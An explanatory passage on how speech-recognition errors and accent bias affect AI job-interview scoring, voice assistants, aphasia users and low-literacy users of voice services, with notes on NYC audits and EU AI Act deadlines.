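The dates have changed since that paper appeared. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as policing and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as certain medical devices. Even police software that counts as high-risk therefore has no accuracy duty under Article 15 until December 2027.

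### Job interviews

Many employers ask applicants to record answers to interview questions with no interviewer present. Pulitzer Center's *Are AI Hiring Tools Racist and Ableist?* (2023) describes software that transcribes the answers and compares the text with interviews of current employees the company considers successful. In Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025), Allison Koenecke says that many of the 100 largest American companies use one such tool, HireVue, and that its scores can help decide who gets another interview or a job. HireVue's chief science officer replied that the assessments help ensure candidates are judged only on job-related grounds.

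The use of transcripts to score applicants is well documented, but it is much less clear whether a transcription error has ever led to an applicant's rejection. This is partly because rejected applicants may never see the transcript. Even an accurate transcript could put some people at a disadvantage. If a company's successful employees are mostly graduates, an applicant who uses dialect grammar may resemble them less in a transcript.

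New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but these compare applicants by sex and by race or ethnicity, so they wouldn't reveal a gap between education levels. The EU's AI Act lists software that evaluates job candidates as high-risk, so tools that score job interviews in the EU will have to meet accuracy requirements from December 2027. Those requirements probably won't apply to tools that transcribe police interviews.

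Some newer AI models can judge a recording directly, without a separate transcript. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reports on a University of Washington study of how Google's and OpenAI's models score speech in interviews and tests. The models gave Chinese and Nigerian speakers lower scores than American and British speakers who read the same script. The bias is in the judgement rather than the transcription, so a speaker could get a perfect transcript and still get a low score. The study grouped people by accent, so it doesn't show whether the models also penalise accents associated with less schooling.

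Scoring only the transcript would hide the applicant's accent, but the score would again depend on the recogniser. Employers may face this choice more often, since *Invisible Filters* (2025) argues that large language models make automated scoring practical for companies that had avoided it as too expensive or technically difficult.

Accent bias seems to vary by task. *VIBE* (2026) measured how much the answers of several audio models changed with the speaker's accent. In a check on 24 second-language speakers, the average difference was 8.25 on the study's scale when the models gave advice and 1.97 when they reviewed job candidates, the lowest of the five tasks. Small differences can still matter in hiring if many applicants have similar scores. The Washington result also suggests that some models show larger differences.

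### Repeating, rewording and giving up

Most errors never reach a court or an employer. They cost users time, and the cost rises faster than one might expect. If each word has the same chance e of being wrong, and one wrong word is enough to spoil a command of n words, then

average number of attempts = 1 / (1 − e)ⁿ

A speaker needs about 1.4 attempts on average to get a six-word command transcribed without errors at a WER of 5%, and 3.8 at 20%. Voice assistants often work despite a wrong "the", so these figures are too high for many commands, but they're about right for dictating a name or an address.

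The formula also assumes that a second attempt succeeds or fails independently of the first, which is often untrue of dialect. The recogniser never got "aye" right for two Newcastle men, so repeating it would not have helped them. The speaker has to adapt, in this case by saying "yes" instead. Cunningham and colleagues list loss of trust and miscommunication, as well as practical failures, among the harms to speakers of African American English.

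People who give up on speech recognition are easy to overlook because they stop producing recordings. A company that measures accuracy only on current users' speech could see its average improve because the people it served worst have left.

Others keep using a recogniser despite its faults. Mei and colleagues surveyed seven members of a support group for people with aphasia. Five used speech recognition often or frequently, and only one said it worked "not well at all". All six who answered a question about style preferred a transcript without fillers, broken-off words or repetitions. The respondents may be unusually keen on technology, and dialect speakers might feel differently about having their grammar corrected, but the answers show that some users don't want a word-for-word transcript.

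### Voice services for people who read little

Recognition errors do more harm to people who can't read well, because speech may be their only way to use a service without help. Someone who reads well can type when a voice service fails. People who can't read well also can't check a transcript on a screen, so they need the service to read back what it recorded.

*Voice Isn't Failing LMICs* (2026), a guest article on ICTworks by the language charity CLEAR Global, gives a sense of how many people this affects. In parts of Mozambique, 81% of women can't read and write, and only 20% understand Portuguese, the official language. The article responds to an earlier complaint on the site that voice-only services often fail small businesses in poorer countries. CLEAR Global blames the training data, in which young men with urban accents are overrepresented and rural women are scarce. It adds that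 Portuguese recognisers usually work better for speakers in Portugal or Brazil than for those in Mozambique. This explanation fits what is known about how developers collect speech, but CLEAR Global works on language data itself and gives no error rates.

The evidence mainly lacks field measurements from 2025 and 2026. The large Indian tests from 2026 use phone conversations between recruited contributors, who had to be comfortable with an app, and their published results don't separate people who can read from people who can't. Older recordings from Mobile Vaani, a rural Indian telephone service that requires no reading, are closer to real use. In 2023, Google's recogniser had a WER on these recordings more than three times its average on read Hindi. Current recognisers would probably do much better, but many callers had poor lines and spoke regional varieties, so even a new result would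 not isolate the effect of schooling.
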